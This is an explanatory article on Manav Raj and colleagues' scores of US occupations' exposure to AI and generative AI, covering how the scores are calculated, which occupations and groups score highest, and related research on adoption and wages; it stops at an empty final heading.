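# Manav Raj's Work on How Exposure to Generative AI Differs Between Occupations and Workers

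## What exposure means and how the scores are calculated

Manav Raj is a researcher at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania who studies how artificial intelligence (AI) affects work. His co-authors on the subject are Edward Felten, of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, and Robert Seamans, of New York University's Stern School of Business. The three built scores that rank occupations in the United States by their exposure to AI. In 2023 they adapted the scores to generative AI, which produces text or images on request.

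Felten, Raj and Seamans introduced the original score, AI Occupational Exposure (AIOE), in *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence* (2021). It covers ten uses of AI at once. They reworked the score twice after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a language model, in November 2022. Their March 2023 paper, *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, calculated exposure to language modelling alone. Their April 2023 paper, *Occupational Heterogeneity in Exposure to Generative AI*, added image generation and looked at who works in the most exposed occupations.

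### The meaning of exposure

Exposure, in all of this work, is the overlap between what AI can do and the abilities an occupation needs. The term is meant to be neutral, without the suggestion of danger it has in everyday use. Felten and colleagues explained in March 2023 that they picked it "so as to be agnostic as to the effects of AI on the occupation". A highly exposed occupation might undergo augmentation, where AI helps workers produce more or better work, or substitution, where AI does work that an employer used to pay a person to do.

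Felten and colleagues had two reasons for keeping the score neutral. First, the outcome depends on features of each occupation that the score leaves out. The same language model could prompt a telemarketer during a call or replace the telemarketer. Second, most measures available in 2021 estimated how likely a machine was to take over an occupation's work. A researcher who starts from such a measure has already assumed an answer to the most important question, which is whether AI replaces labour or complements it. With a neutral score, the researcher can identify the exposed occupations, follow their employment and pay, and use the data to find out when AI does each. They proposed using the AIOE this way.

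Economists still use the AIOE this way. In *Practice Makes Perfect*, Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero (2026) sorted occupations by their AIOE and compared how pay changed in the top and bottom quarters after ChatGPT's release. They valued the score because it is neutral and because it predates ChatGPT, so nobody could have tuned it to fit the wage changes that followed.

The scores cover only software, not robots, self-driving warehouse vehicles or other machines that handle physical objects, which is one reason manual occupations score low. A roofer's low score is not evidence that roofing is safe from automation in general.

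### From ratings of abilities to a score for an occupation

The conference slides *Occupational Exposure to AI* (Seamans, 2024) show the method as three columns, with ten AI applications on the left, 52 human abilities in the middle, and about 800 occupations on the right. The calculation links the applications to the abilities, and the abilities to the occupations.

Two of the ten applications are real-time video games and strategy games such as chess. Three others are image generation, image recognition and visual question answering, which means working out what is going on in a still image. The rest are speech recognition, translation, language modelling, reading comprehension and the recognition of instrumental music tracks. Felten and colleagues took the list from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights nonprofit that tracked progress in AI, and kept the applications with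 recorded progress from 2010 onward. The abilities come from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and range from oral comprehension and inductive reasoning to arm-hand steadiness.

To link applications to abilities, Felten, Raj and Seamans surveyed gig workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. The survey produced 520 numbers between 0 and 1, one for how related each application is to each ability. The public repository *AIOE and Related Datasets* contains all of them, along with the data and code for the two generative scores, so anyone can rerun the calculation with other choices.

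Write xᵢⱼ for the relatedness of application i to ability j. The exposure of ability j is then

Aⱼ = Σᵢ αᵢ xᵢⱼ

where αᵢ is the weight on application i. The 2021 AIOE sets every α to 1. An ability with a relatedness of 0.5 to all ten applications therefore has an exposure of 5. For the language modelling score, the authors set α to 1 for language modelling and to 0 for the other nine applications. The image generation score gives the 1 to image generation instead. Nothing else in the calculation changes.

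The second step turns abilities into occupations. O*NET rates each ability twice for every occupation: for importance, on a scale that ends at 5, and for the level the occupation requires, which the authors call prevalence, on a scale that ends at 7. The authors divide each rating by its maximum so that the two count equally. With Lⱼₖ for the prevalence of ability j in occupation k and Iⱼₖ for its importance, the occupation's score is

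Scoreₖ = Σⱼ (Aⱼ × Lⱼₖ × Iⱼₖ) ÷ Σⱼ (Lⱼₖ × Iⱼₖ)

An occupation's exposure score is a weighted average of the ability exposures. For chief executives, O*NET rates oral comprehension at 4.5 for importance and 4.88 for prevalence, which gives it a weight of about 0.63. Static strength has a prevalence of 0, so it doesn't count toward their score.

The division matters because a plain sum would favour occupations that draw on many abilities. Surgeons and physicists both score near the top on the plain sum, at 3.28 and 3.14 standard deviations above the mean. But surgeons need physical and sensory abilities as well as cognitive ones, while physicists rely on a narrower and mostly cognitive set. After the division, physicists rank 61st, at 1.35 standard deviations above the mean, and surgeons fall to 387th, just below the mean.

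Finally, the authors merge closely related O*NET occupations, which reduces the 2021 list from 832 to 774, and standardise the scores to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. An occupation with a score of 1 is therefore one standard deviation more exposed than the average occupation. This average counts each occupation once, however many people work in it. Many occupations have negative scores because they are below the mean, and Felten and colleagues warn against reading these as negative exposure. A score of 2 does not mean twice the exposure of a score of 1, and no score means that AI can do a particular share of an occupation's work. The scores rank occupations by exposure but cannot be used to count tasks or jobs.

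### A worked example

The example below uses invented numbers and only three of the 52 abilities. The weights for each occupation have already been divided by their total, so they add up to 1.

| Ability | Relatedness to language modelling | Relatedness to image generation | Telemarketer's weight | Interior designer's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oral comprehension | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Visualization | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
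| Manual dexterity | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The telemarketer's raw language modelling score is (0.8 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.2) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.75. For image generation it is (0.8 × 0.2) + (0.1 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.27. The interior designer's raw scores are (0.3 × 0.9) + (0.6 × 0.2) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.40 for language modelling and (0.3 × 0.2) + (0.6 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.62 for image generation.

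If both applications count equally, as all ten do in the AIOE, the telemarketer scores 0.75 + 0.27 = 1.02 and the interior designer scores 0.40 + 0.62 = 1.02. Their combined scores are the same even though the telemarketer is more exposed to one application and the interior designer to the other. Scoring each application separately shows this difference, provided the applications draw on different abilities.

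### How much the language modelling score adds

The language modelling scores differ little from the original AIOE scores. Felten and colleagues found a correlation of 0.979 between the two across occupations, so a linear fit on the original scores accounts for about 96 percent (0.979 squared) of the variation in the language modelling scores. When both are standardised, an occupation's two scores typically differ by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

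The reason is that the crowd workers tied all ten applications most closely to cognitive and sensory abilities, and every application most strongly to cognitive ones. An occupation that relies heavily on reasoning and comprehension therefore scores high whichever application is counted. Felten and colleagues give the example of surgeons and meat slaughterers, who need similar dexterity and steadiness of hand. Surgeons are at the 52nd percentile of the AIOE and slaughterers at the 2nd, because surgery also takes problem solving and reasoning. Another reason is probably that four of the ten applications (language modelling, reading comprehension, translation and speech recognition) deal with words, so the AIOE already leaned towards language before anyone narrowed it.

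This limits what the newer score can show. Finding that highly paid occupations have high language modelling scores adds little evidence beyond the same finding about the AIOE. The language modelling score also does little to help separate the effects of chatbots from those of AI software in general, since the same occupations are exposed to both. It differs from the AIOE mainly in how it orders occupations with similar scores, particularly at the top, where only four occupations are among the 20 most exposed on both lists. A difference of a fifth of a standard deviation is enough to change the order in this way.

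The image generation score looks more distinct. In Seamans's slides, the 20 occupations most exposed to image generation include none of the 20 most exposed to language modelling. Comparing two short lists is weaker evidence than a correlation across all occupations, though, and even closely matched scores tend to differ in their exact rankings at the top.

### Limits of the method

The scores depend on 520 ratings from people who were not chosen for their knowledge of AI or of the occupations. To check whether this mattered, the authors rebuilt the matrix using only respondents with graduate degrees, then only those with degrees in computer science or engineering, and got consistent results. This makes it less likely that careless or uninformed respondents distorted the scores, but it can't reveal mistakes that raters with and without those degrees shared. The authors also compared the scores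 with job postings and found that postings for occupations with a higher AIOE list AI skills more often. This supports using the score as a guide to where AI turns up, but it doesn't establish whether the individual ratings are right.

The raters also gave their answers before ChatGPT was released. The 2021 article defines language modelling as "the ability to model, predict, or mimic human language", which was a fair description of the field at the time but hardly suggests a program that can draft contracts or explain a tax form. In 2023 the authors changed the weights on the applications but kept the old ratings. Someone who has used a chatbot every day might well rate deductive reasoning, for example, differently.

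A third gap is that no term in the formula represents how capable current models are. The α weights can't do this when only one application is switched on, because doubling α for language modelling doubles every occupation's raw score, and standardisation then removes the doubling. A telemarketer's score is therefore the same for the first version of ChatGPT as for any model released since. The ranking would stay correct if models improved evenly across all abilities, but uneven improvement would make it out of date, and only a new set of ratings could correct it. An earlier version of the method, from 2018, accounted for measured progress between 2010 and 2015, but the authors dropped that feature to make the AIOE forward-looking.

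The AIOE makes two simplifications that matter less for the generative scores. It gives equal weight to ten applications that partly overlap, such as image recognition and visual question answering, and it treats their effects as independent. Felten and colleagues acknowledge that applications may interact but judge the possible combinations too many to model. Each generative score counts only one application, so it avoids the weighting problem. The interaction problem partly remains, because a single product can now handle text, speech and images together, while the scores treat each separately.

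### The contrast with a task-based measure

Abilities are also a coarse description of work. *Follow the money* (2024), which measures exposure through the products of AI startups, treats the AIOE as a measure of potential exposure only, because abilities are too general to refer to specific tasks. The most cited alternative starts with tasks. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) took 19,265 tasks and 2,087 work activities from O*NET. Human annotators and GPT-4 then judged whether access to a language model could cut the time each one takes by at least half, with no loss of quality. Tasks that would need extra software built on top of the model to achieve this count half in their main measure.

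This method gives the share of an occupation's tasks that are exposed, which the AIOE cannot provide. Eloundou and colleagues estimate that about 80 percent of US workers are in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 percent are in occupations with at least half exposed. The annotators had reviewed the output of OpenAI's models, so they knew the technology far better than a typical gig worker did in 2021, but they knew less about the work. The researchers acknowledge that this may have biased judgments about unfamiliar occupations.

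Tying the judgments to actual models makes the scores less stable. In *AI Exposure Scores*, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) describe a replication that applied the same rubric with three newer models as judges, and average exposure diverged 3.6-fold. The AIOE avoids this instability by leaving model capability out.

Levy Yeyati and colleagues see another difference, that the task-based measure builds in a judgment about substitution. This overstates what the definition includes, since Eloundou and colleagues also decline to distinguish between tools that help workers and tools that displace them. But the claim has some basis, because in Eloundou and colleagues' trial labelling, a time saving of one half corresponded closely to whether the software could do the core of a task or nearly all of it. That is closer to a judgment about who does the work than a rating of how related language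 modelling is to oral comprehension would be.

A study's results can depend on which exposure measure it uses. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) compared the AIOE and a language-model exposure score with working conditions in 754 occupations. Initially, higher exposure on either measure was associated with lower scores on the selected conditions. After full adjustment for physical demands and other occupational features, the association remained for the AIOE, but the estimates for the language-model score no longer ruled out there being no association.

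## Which occupations score highest and who works in them

Telemarketers are the occupation most exposed to language modelling, and interior designers are the most exposed to image generation. Seamans gives the top 20 for each score, of which these are the first ten:

| Rank | Language modelling | Image generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Telemarketers | Interior designers |
| 2 | Postsecondary teachers of English | Architects (other than landscape and naval) |
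| 3 | Postsecondary teachers of foreign languages | Chemical engineers |
| 4 | Postsecondary teachers of history | Art directors |
| 5 | Postsecondary teachers of law | Astronomers |
| 6 | Postsecondary teachers of philosophy and religion | Mechanical drafters |
| 7 | Postsecondary teachers of sociology | Mining and geological engineers |
| 8 | Postsecondary teachers of political science | Civil engineers |
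| 9 | Postsecondary teachers of criminal justice | Commercial and industrial designers |
| 10 | Sociologists | Film and video editors |

Fourteen of the 20 occupations most exposed to language modelling are postsecondary teaching jobs. Only one of these, history teachers, is also in the top 20 of Felten and colleagues' original AIOE. That list has more financial and administrative jobs, such as budget analysts and procurement clerks. The image generation list consists mostly of engineers, drafters and people who design or edit visual material.

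### Why the two lists differ

The abilities each job requires explain most of the contrast. In O*NET OnLine's *Telemarketers*, the Department of Labor lists six main abilities: oral comprehension, oral expression, speech clarity, speech recognition, selective attention and written comprehension. All but selective attention involve speech or text. O*NET OnLine's *Interior Designers* lists the same six and 13 more, including originality, visualization and the ability to tell colours apart.

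An occupation's score is an average over its abilities, so the designer's extra abilities lower the language modelling score and raise the image generation score. Telemarketers rank first for language modelling because they do little at work besides talk, listen and read. A law professor handles much harder language but presumably also relies more on forms of reasoning that the crowd workers tied less closely to language modelling.

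Air traffic controllers rank 15th for image generation, probably because they have to picture where planes are and where they are heading. Image generators aren't expected to direct aircraft, so a high score for an application doesn't necessarily mean it is useful in that job.

An industry's score is the average of its occupations' scores, weighted by employment. Legal services and securities firms score highest for language modelling, while architectural and engineering services and specialised design services score highest for image generation. Eleven industries, including law, insurance and software publishing, are in the top 20 for both applications, whereas the lists of top occupations don't overlap. Industries overlap more because their averages include everyone who works in an office.

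### Pay, education and creativity

In *Generative AI Requires Broad Labor Policy Considerations*, Felten, Raj and Seamans (2024) found that exposure on both generative scores rises with an occupation's median salary, the education it requires and the importance of creative abilities. The salaries are government estimates for 2021, and the education levels come from O*NET. These findings support Felten and colleagues' April 2023 suggestion that highly educated, highly paid, white-collar occupations may be the most exposed.

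Telemarketers, who top the language modelling list, are one exception to the profile. Their work usually requires a high school diploma, and their median pay was $34,410 in 2024, according to O*NET OnLine. Interior designers had a median of $63,490, and most jobs at their level of preparation require a bachelor's degree.

The result for creativity is weaker evidence than it looks, because some positive correlation with exposure follows from how the two were measured. Felten and colleagues measured creativity as the share of an occupation's ability weights that goes to originality and category flexibility (the ability to use different sets of rules for grouping things). Both are cognitive abilities, and both are among the 52 that determine the exposure score. An occupation with high weights on these two is likely to have high weights on cognitive abilities in general, which raise exposure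 to every application.

A similar doubt applies to the correlations with pay and education. Rai argues in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* that the AIOE largely measures the cognitive content of work under a new name. If so, the correlation with pay mostly reflects the known tendency of cognitive work to pay better.

Rai's argument fits the way the scores work, but cognitive content doesn't explain every difference between them. In the 2021 article by Felten and colleagues, cognitive abilities make up 80 percent of the weighted abilities of both accountants and mathematical technicians, yet accountants are at the 99th percentile of the AIOE and the technicians at the 68th. Accountants score higher because their remaining abilities are nearly all sensory, while almost half of the technicians' are physical or involve motor control. So the score reflects more than cognitive content,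 though the addition here is another distinction between desk work and physical work, which existed long before generative AI.

### What a binned scatter plot hides

The evidence for these correlations is a set of binned scatter plots, in which each point shows the averages for a group of occupations. For the March 2023 paper, Felten and colleagues matched language modelling scores to wages for 708 occupations, sorted the occupations by score into 20 equal bins of about 35, and plotted the average score and average wage of each bin. They described the correlation with wages as strong and statistically significant but gave no coefficient.

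Averaging makes a trend easier to see, but it also makes the relationship look stronger than it is. Suppose exposure accounted for only a quarter of the variation in pay between occupations. Averaging occupations in bins of 35 would cancel out most of the remaining variation, so exposure would account for roughly nine-tenths of the variation between the 20 points. A reader who sees only the points can't tell this case from one where exposure predicts pay almost perfectly.

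The plots also hide exceptions. In the wage plot, telemarketers share the top bin with judges and law professors, whose salaries raise the average. The 2024 plots instead sort occupations by the other variable, such as salary, and average the exposure scores. This puts telemarketers in a bin of low-paid occupations, where the low average hides their high score.

The bins also hold equal numbers of occupations, not workers, so telemarketing, with 67,400 workers nationwide, counts as much as an occupation with millions.

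### From occupations to people

Felten and colleagues also plotted exposure against the demographic make-up of each occupation's workforce, using census survey data. Exposure is higher in occupations with larger shares of female, White and Asian workers, and lower in those with larger shares of Black and Hispanic workers.

It would be natural to conclude that the average woman is more exposed than the average man. That may be true, but a correlation across occupations can't establish it, as an invented example shows:

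| Occupation | Score | Workers | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | 10,000 | 90% |
| B | +1 | 100,000 | 40% |
| C | −1 | 10,000 | 10% |
| D | −1 | 100,000 | 60% |

The share of women averages 65 percent in the two high-scoring occupations and 35 percent in the two low-scoring ones, so exposure and the female share are positively correlated. But the average man is more exposed than the average woman, since 61,000 of the 110,000 men work in high-scoring occupations, compared with 49,000 of the 110,000 women. The two results differ because the correlation counts each occupation equally, while the larger high-scoring occupation employs mostly men and the larger low-scoring one employs mostly women.

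Counting workers instead of occupations solves this problem, but it can't show whether a woman is more exposed than a man who does the same job, because everyone in an occupation gets the same score.

### The same scores applied to college majors

Some of the demographic pattern reverses when the same scores are applied to college graduates. In the Federal Reserve's *Educational Exposure to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Jean Xiao Timmerman used about 376,000 responses to the National Survey of College Graduates from 2013 to 2021. Timmerman assigned each graduate their occupation's two generative scores, averaged the scores by college major, and compared the averages with the make-up of each major's graduates.

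| Group's share | Exposure across occupations | Language modelling, across majors | Image generation, across majors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | Positive | Not significant | −0.67 |
| White | Positive | Not significant | −0.29 |
| Asian | Positive | Not significant | 0.47 |
| Black | Negative | Not significant | −0.25 |
| Hispanic | Negative | 0.21 | Not significant |

The second column gives the signs from Felten and colleagues' 2024 article, and the other two columns give Timmerman's correlation coefficients. The results for Asian and Black graduates match the pattern across occupations, at least for image generation. The signs for women and White graduates are reversed for image generation, and the sign for Hispanic graduates is reversed for language modelling.

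The reversal is most substantial for women. The share of women in a major has a correlation of −0.67 with its image generation exposure, and accounts for about 45 percent of the variation between majors. The reversal is most likely due to the survey leaving out everyone without a degree. Across the whole workforce, many of the occupations with the fewest women are manual ones with very low scores, such as roofing and structural ironwork. Few roofers are college graduates, so they barely affect the survey. Among graduates, men are concentrated in engineering and computing, the two groups of majors with the highest image generation scores. Nursing, where most graduates are women, is among the ten least exposed majors on both scores.

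For language modelling, by contrast, the trend line rises very slightly with the share of women, according to the plot descriptions in the Federal Reserve's *Educational Exposure to Generative Artificial Intelligence, Accessible Data* (2025), but the relationship isn't significant.

The absence of workers without degrees probably explains the Hispanic result too. If Hispanic workers' lower exposure comes mainly from manual jobs that don't require a degree, it should disappear among graduates. The positive correlation found instead is weak, since 0.21 corresponds to only about 4 percent of the variation between majors.

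The pattern for White graduates may be partly arithmetic. Majors with larger shares of Asian graduates are more exposed to image generation, and an unusually large Asian share leaves less of the total for White graduates.

Scores for majors also differ from scores for occupations because each major's score blends the many jobs its graduates take. For example, 30 percent of political science graduates work in management and 35 percent in legal or office occupations. Timmerman also standardised the averages again, so a negative score means a major is less exposed than the average major, not the average occupation. On the original scale, graduates have a mean language modelling score of 0.76, well above the occupational average of zero.

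Timmerman suggests that image generation may affect women, White people and Black people less than other groups. This suggestion has the same problem as the invented example, because the correlations compare majors of very different sizes. Accounting has more than 200 times as many graduates as astronomy.

Neither set of signs is wrong. Felten and colleagues' results cover occupations across the whole economy, while Timmerman's cover fields of study among people who already have degrees. Timmerman's results are more useful to a university planning its courses, but citing either set as a general fact about women or Hispanic workers would be a mistake.

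### Exposure measured from real use

All of these results depend on the crowd workers' ratings from before ChatGPT. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, used a measure based partly on what people do with a chatbot. They work for Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude and published the study in March 2026. The measure starts from the task ratings by Eloundou and colleagues and counts a task only if a language model could in theory speed it up and people already use Claude enough for that task in their work. Automated use counts in full and augmentative use counts half. An occupation's score is the share of its tasks that count, weighted by the time workers spend on them.

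Computer programmers rank first, with 75 percent of their work covered, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry keyers have 67 percent of their work covered. None of these three occupations is in the top 20 for language modelling or image generation. Thirty percent of workers, including cooks, bartenders and motorcycle mechanics, have no coverage.

The exposed workers nevertheless have much the same profile. Massenkoff and McCrory compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30 percent who have no coverage, using a household survey from the three months before ChatGPT's release. The exposed group was older and earned 47 percent more on average. Its share of women was 16 percentage points higher, its share of White workers was 11 points higher, and its share of Asian workers was almost twice as high. In the exposed group, 17.4 percent had graduate degrees, compared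 with 4.5 percent of those with no coverage.

This comparison is better evidence about people than the binned plots because it counts workers. But it exaggerates the contrast by leaving out the roughly 45 percent of workers in between, and it reflects the use of only one company's model. The profile also holds under a very different ranking, which suggests that it depends on the broad division between office work and manual work, and that the exact order of occupations at the top matters little.

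An earlier study found similar patterns, except on pay. Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns (2025), in *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks and the effect on wages*, combined Anthropic's usage data with census employment figures. According to a summary by Equitable Growth, the research organisation that published the results, women are more likely than men to work in highly exposed occupations, including within most racial groups. White and Asian workers are more exposed than Black and Hispanic workers, as are college graduates compared with people without degrees.

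But overall exposure has only a slight positive correlation with earnings, partly because augmenting and automating uses have opposite relationships with pay. The 47 percent gap looks much larger, but comparing the two ends of the distribution can produce a large gap even when the relationship across all workers is modest. Both studies also rely on Anthropic's data, so their agreement on the rest of the profile is less independent than it might seem.

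### Implications for inequality

Felten and colleagues see potential implications for income inequality in the link between exposure and pay, but say that working them out requires knowing when AI automates work and when it augments it. If generative AI mostly makes exposed workers more productive and employers pay them for it, the pay gap widens because the gains go to people who already earn more. Black and Hispanic workers would then be at a disadvantage because they are less exposed. If AI mostly replaces exposed workers, the losses fall more heavily on well-paid graduates and the gap could narrow, though telemarketers would lose out as well.

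The Federal Reserve note describes earlier forecasts that differ in the same way. Michael Webb argued in 2020 that AI would reduce the gap between high and low earners but increase inequality within the top tenth. Pizzinelli and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund modelled three scenarios in 2024. Before accounting for productivity gains, inequality in labour income fell in the scenario with high displacement. Inequality in wealth and capital income rose in all three. Exposure scores can't capture inequality in wealth and capital income because they describe people's work, not their assets.

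## Differences between workers in the same occupation

Two telemarketers always have the same exposure score, even if one reads from a script all day and the other negotiates with business customers, or if one started last month and the other 20 years ago. This is because the formula uses no information about individual workers.

The heterogeneity in the title of Felten and colleagues' April 2023 paper is between occupations and between the demographic groups who work in them. They didn't set out to measure differences between workers in the same occupation. In 2024, Seamans predicted "lots of within-occupation heterogeneity" and noted that less experienced workers had gained more from AI in recent experiments. He based this prediction on other research, and the exposure scores provide no evidence for or against it.

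In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied customer support agents who gained access to an AI assistant. The agents resolved 14 percent more issues per hour on average, but novice and low-skilled agents improved by 34 percent, while the most experienced and skilled agents barely changed.

### Who uses generative AI

Workers in the same occupation also differ in adoption, meaning whether they use generative AI at work at all. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) measured this in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* with a national online survey of US adults aged 18 to 64. About 5,000 people responded in each of four waves between August 2025 and May 2026. Workers named their occupation and saw the ten work activities that O*NET rates as most important for it. They marked the activities they do, and then the ones for which they regularly use generative AI. The researchers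 could therefore compare workers in the same job, and even workers who do the same task.

By May 2026, 45 percent of workers used generative AI for work. Adoption over the four waves ranged from 5 percent of animal caretakers to 87 percent of computer and information research scientists. But in about 40 percent of occupations the rate was between 20 and 50 percent, which means many users have colleagues in the same job who don't use it.

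Bick and colleagues compared adoption rates across occupations with six exposure measures. The 2021 AIOE had the highest correlation, 0.727, and accounts for about 53 percent of the variation in adoption between occupations (R-squared 0.529). The version of Eloundou and colleagues' measure that assumes the most capable AI had a correlation of 0.704, while a 2018 measure of suitability for machine learning had a correlation of only 0.077. The AIOE's result is good for a score that predates ChatGPT. Rai could still be right that the AIOE mostly measures cognitive work, because adoption is highest in professional and computing jobs, and a plain measure of cognitive work might also predict adoption well.

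The AIOE is much less informative about individuals. It explains 8.6 percent of the variation in whether a particular worker uses generative AI. Even a worker's exact occupation explains only 17.6 percent.

Both results can hold because an occupation's adoption rate is an average that doesn't show how its workers differ. Suppose two occupations are the same size, and 65 percent of workers use AI in the first and 25 percent in the second. A score that separates the two occupations accounts for all the variation between them. But using it to guess that everyone in the first occupation uses AI and no one in the second does would give the wrong answer for about 30 percent of the workers. The score's R-squared for individuals would be only about 0.16.

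In the survey, occupation accounts for 17.6 percent of the variation between workers. The AIOE captures about half of that, or about 9 percent of the total.

Bick and colleagues tested the AIOE, not the two generative scores. The language modelling score probably performs similarly, given the correlation of 0.979 that Felten and colleagues found between it and the AIOE. Even so, a correlation that high leaves some room. The language modelling score's correlation with adoption must lie within

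0.979 × 0.727 ± √(1 − 0.979²) × √(1 − 0.727²)

or between about 0.57 and 0.85. The range is approximate because the two studies group and weight occupations differently. The result says less about the image generation score, whose top occupations are quite different.

### Why colleagues differ in their use of AI

Lasting differences between people explain much more of the variation in whether workers use AI for a task than the task does. Bick and colleagues found that the task explained 11 percent of this variation. Adding education, race, sex and age raised the share explained to only 13 percent, but allowing for each person's general tendency to use AI raised it to 44 percent. That tendency partly reflects occupation, but occupation alone explained only about 11 percent.

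The researchers think learning is one cause, because someone who has learned to use AI for one task can more easily use it for others. Among current users, those who had already used AI six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks; the average worker performs 4.7 tasks. Early users may simply be keener on the technology, so Bick and colleagues also compared workers in similar occupations whose other tasks differed in how often people generally use AI for them. Workers were more likely to use AI for a given task when their other tasks were ones people more often use AI for.

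Some barriers apply to whole occupations. Only 8 percent of receptionists and information clerks use generative AI, although Eloundou and colleagues' measure predicts 54 percent. Bick and colleagues suggest that clerical workers may have weaker technology skills or face rules on compliance and confidential data. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of European workplaces, likewise describes the step from technical exposure to adoption as "far from mechanical".

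### Exposure spread across a job or concentrated in a few tasks

An occupation's score is also an average over the parts of a job, so it can't show whether AI affects most of the work or only a small part of it. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* that this difference matters for employment. They criticise occupation-level measures, including an earlier one by Felten, Raj and Seamans, for leaving out differences within occupations.

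Hampole and colleagues base their own measure on the résumés of employees who build AI applications. They used language models to extract what each firm's applications do, then calculated how similar these uses were in meaning to the tasks O*NET lists for each occupation. An occupation's exposure can therefore differ between employers. Firms later asked for fewer of the skills related to exposed tasks in their job postings, so the researchers treat this exposure as substitution, which is a narrower concept than the neutral exposure in the AIOE.

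They then separated an occupation's average task exposure from the concentration of that exposure in a few tasks. For example, two jobs might each have five equally important tasks and an average exposure of 0.2. In the first job, every task has an exposure of 0.2. In the second, one task has an exposure of 1 and the other four have none.

Hampole and colleagues describe a basic customer service chatbot that can do a little of almost everything a customer service worker does. The worker has few other tasks to move to, so the firm needs fewer workers. Software that files expense reports, by contrast, takes over one chore. The worker has more time for the remaining tasks and becomes more productive at them, which can make the firm want more people in that occupation.

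Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't could mislead, because adopters may have been growing at a different rate anyway. Hampole and colleagues therefore used each firm's history of hiring from particular universities. If those universities later produced more AI graduates, the firm could adopt AI more cheaply for reasons that had little to do with its own prospects.

In their preferred estimates, a one-standard-deviation increase in average exposure reduces an occupation's share of employment within a firm by about 14.5 percent over five years. The same increase in concentration raises the share by about 7.5 percent. An occupation one standard deviation higher on both would therefore lose roughly 7 percent of its share, about half the loss expected from average exposure alone.

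These figures mostly reflect older forms of AI, since the adoption data end in 2023. They also leave out firms that buy AI from outside suppliers. The distinction between average exposure and concentration should still apply to generative AI, but the effects may differ in size.

### The return to schooling

Workers in one occupation also differ in education and experience, and Levy Yeyati and colleagues estimated how the pay associated with each changed after ChatGPT's release. They took workers' earnings, education and experience from the US Current Population Survey for January 2018 to June 2026, and used the AIOE only to group occupations by exposure. They compared the most exposed quarter of occupations, such as software developers, secretaries and accountants, with the least exposed quarter, such as truck drivers, waiters and construction labourers.

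The return to schooling is the extra pay associated with one more year of education among otherwise similar workers. Levy Yeyati and colleagues measure it in log points, each worth about 1 percent of pay when the difference is small. The return fell from 7.5 to 6.9 log points in exposed occupations, while it stayed at 1.7 in the comparison group. They estimate that the return in exposed occupations fell by 0.55 log points relative to the comparison group. The expected pay gap between two workers in the same exposed occupation with four years' difference in schooling narrowed from about 35 percent to 32 percent.

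They explain the fall by distinguishing knowledge that people can write down from judgment they acquire through practice. Schools mostly teach the first kind, and generative AI now supplies it cheaply, so employers have less reason to pay extra for it. An extra year of schooling therefore brings a smaller pay advantage, but this doesn't mean that educated workers have become less productive.

A placebo test supports the timing. When the researchers moved the date of ChatGPT's release to January 2020 and used data only up to 2021, they found almost no change. But when they compared the second-lowest quarter of occupations by exposure with the lowest, they found a fall of 0.49 log points, although neither group is highly exposed. Levy Yeyati and colleagues point out that the gap between these groups was already narrowing before ChatGPT, whereas the gap in their main comparison was stable. Even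 so, the test shows that a similar fall can arise without much exposure to AI.

The estimated fall also depends on how the researchers treat top earners. The Census Bureau caps the highest earnings it records, which affects 11.5 percent of observations in exposed occupations, and it changed its method in April 2023. When the researchers applied one consistent cap to the whole period, they found a fall of 0.53. Using the new capped values as recorded shrank the estimate to 0.09, but that check is less convincing because those values assign the same pay to every top earner in a given month, which erases any link between schooling and pay among them.

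### The return to experience

Levy Yeyati and colleagues found that the return to experience in exposed occupations rose for workers early in their careers and fell for those later on, relative to the comparison group. They count experience as the years since a worker left school. The return to another year rose by 0.26 log points at three years of experience, didn't change significantly at 15 years, and fell by 0.12 log points at 25 years. In their main model the change turns negative at about 18 years, though the exact point varies across more flexible models.

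They explain this by arguing that practical judgment becomes more valuable when written knowledge is easy to get, and that people learn such judgment fastest early in their careers. Later, they argue, more of a worker's experience consists of routines that the new technology makes obsolete. The late-career result is less certain, because there are signs that the exposed and comparison groups were already diverging before ChatGPT.

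A higher return to early experience means that each additional year early in a career brings a larger pay increase, so beginners fall further behind colleagues who have worked longer. The estimated changes between three and 18 years of experience add up to a gain of about 2 log points for a worker with 18 years relative to one with three. Levy Yeyati and colleagues describe the change as favouring less experienced workers, which is true of the pay they gain from another year of experience but not of their pay relative to mid-career colleagues.

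The researchers repeated the analysis with other exposure measures:

| Measure used to sort occupations | Return to schooling | Return to experience at 3 years | Return to experience at 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIOE | −0.55 | +0.26 | −0.12 |
| Language modelling score | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.33 | −0.10 |
| Image generation score | −0.70 | +0.14 (not significant) | −0.17 |
| Eloundou and colleagues' measure | −0.42 | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.09 |

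All figures are changes in log points. The late-career result for the language modelling score is unreliable because it fails the test for earlier divergence.

The schooling results fit the proposed explanation poorly. Chatbots are the products that make written knowledge easy to obtain, so the fall should be clearest for the language modelling score, but there is almost none. Levy Yeyati and colleagues treat the estimates for the two generative scores as exploratory. The contrast also shows that even two closely correlated scores can produce different results, because a small change in ranking moves some occupations into or out of the groups.

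### Jobs for young workers

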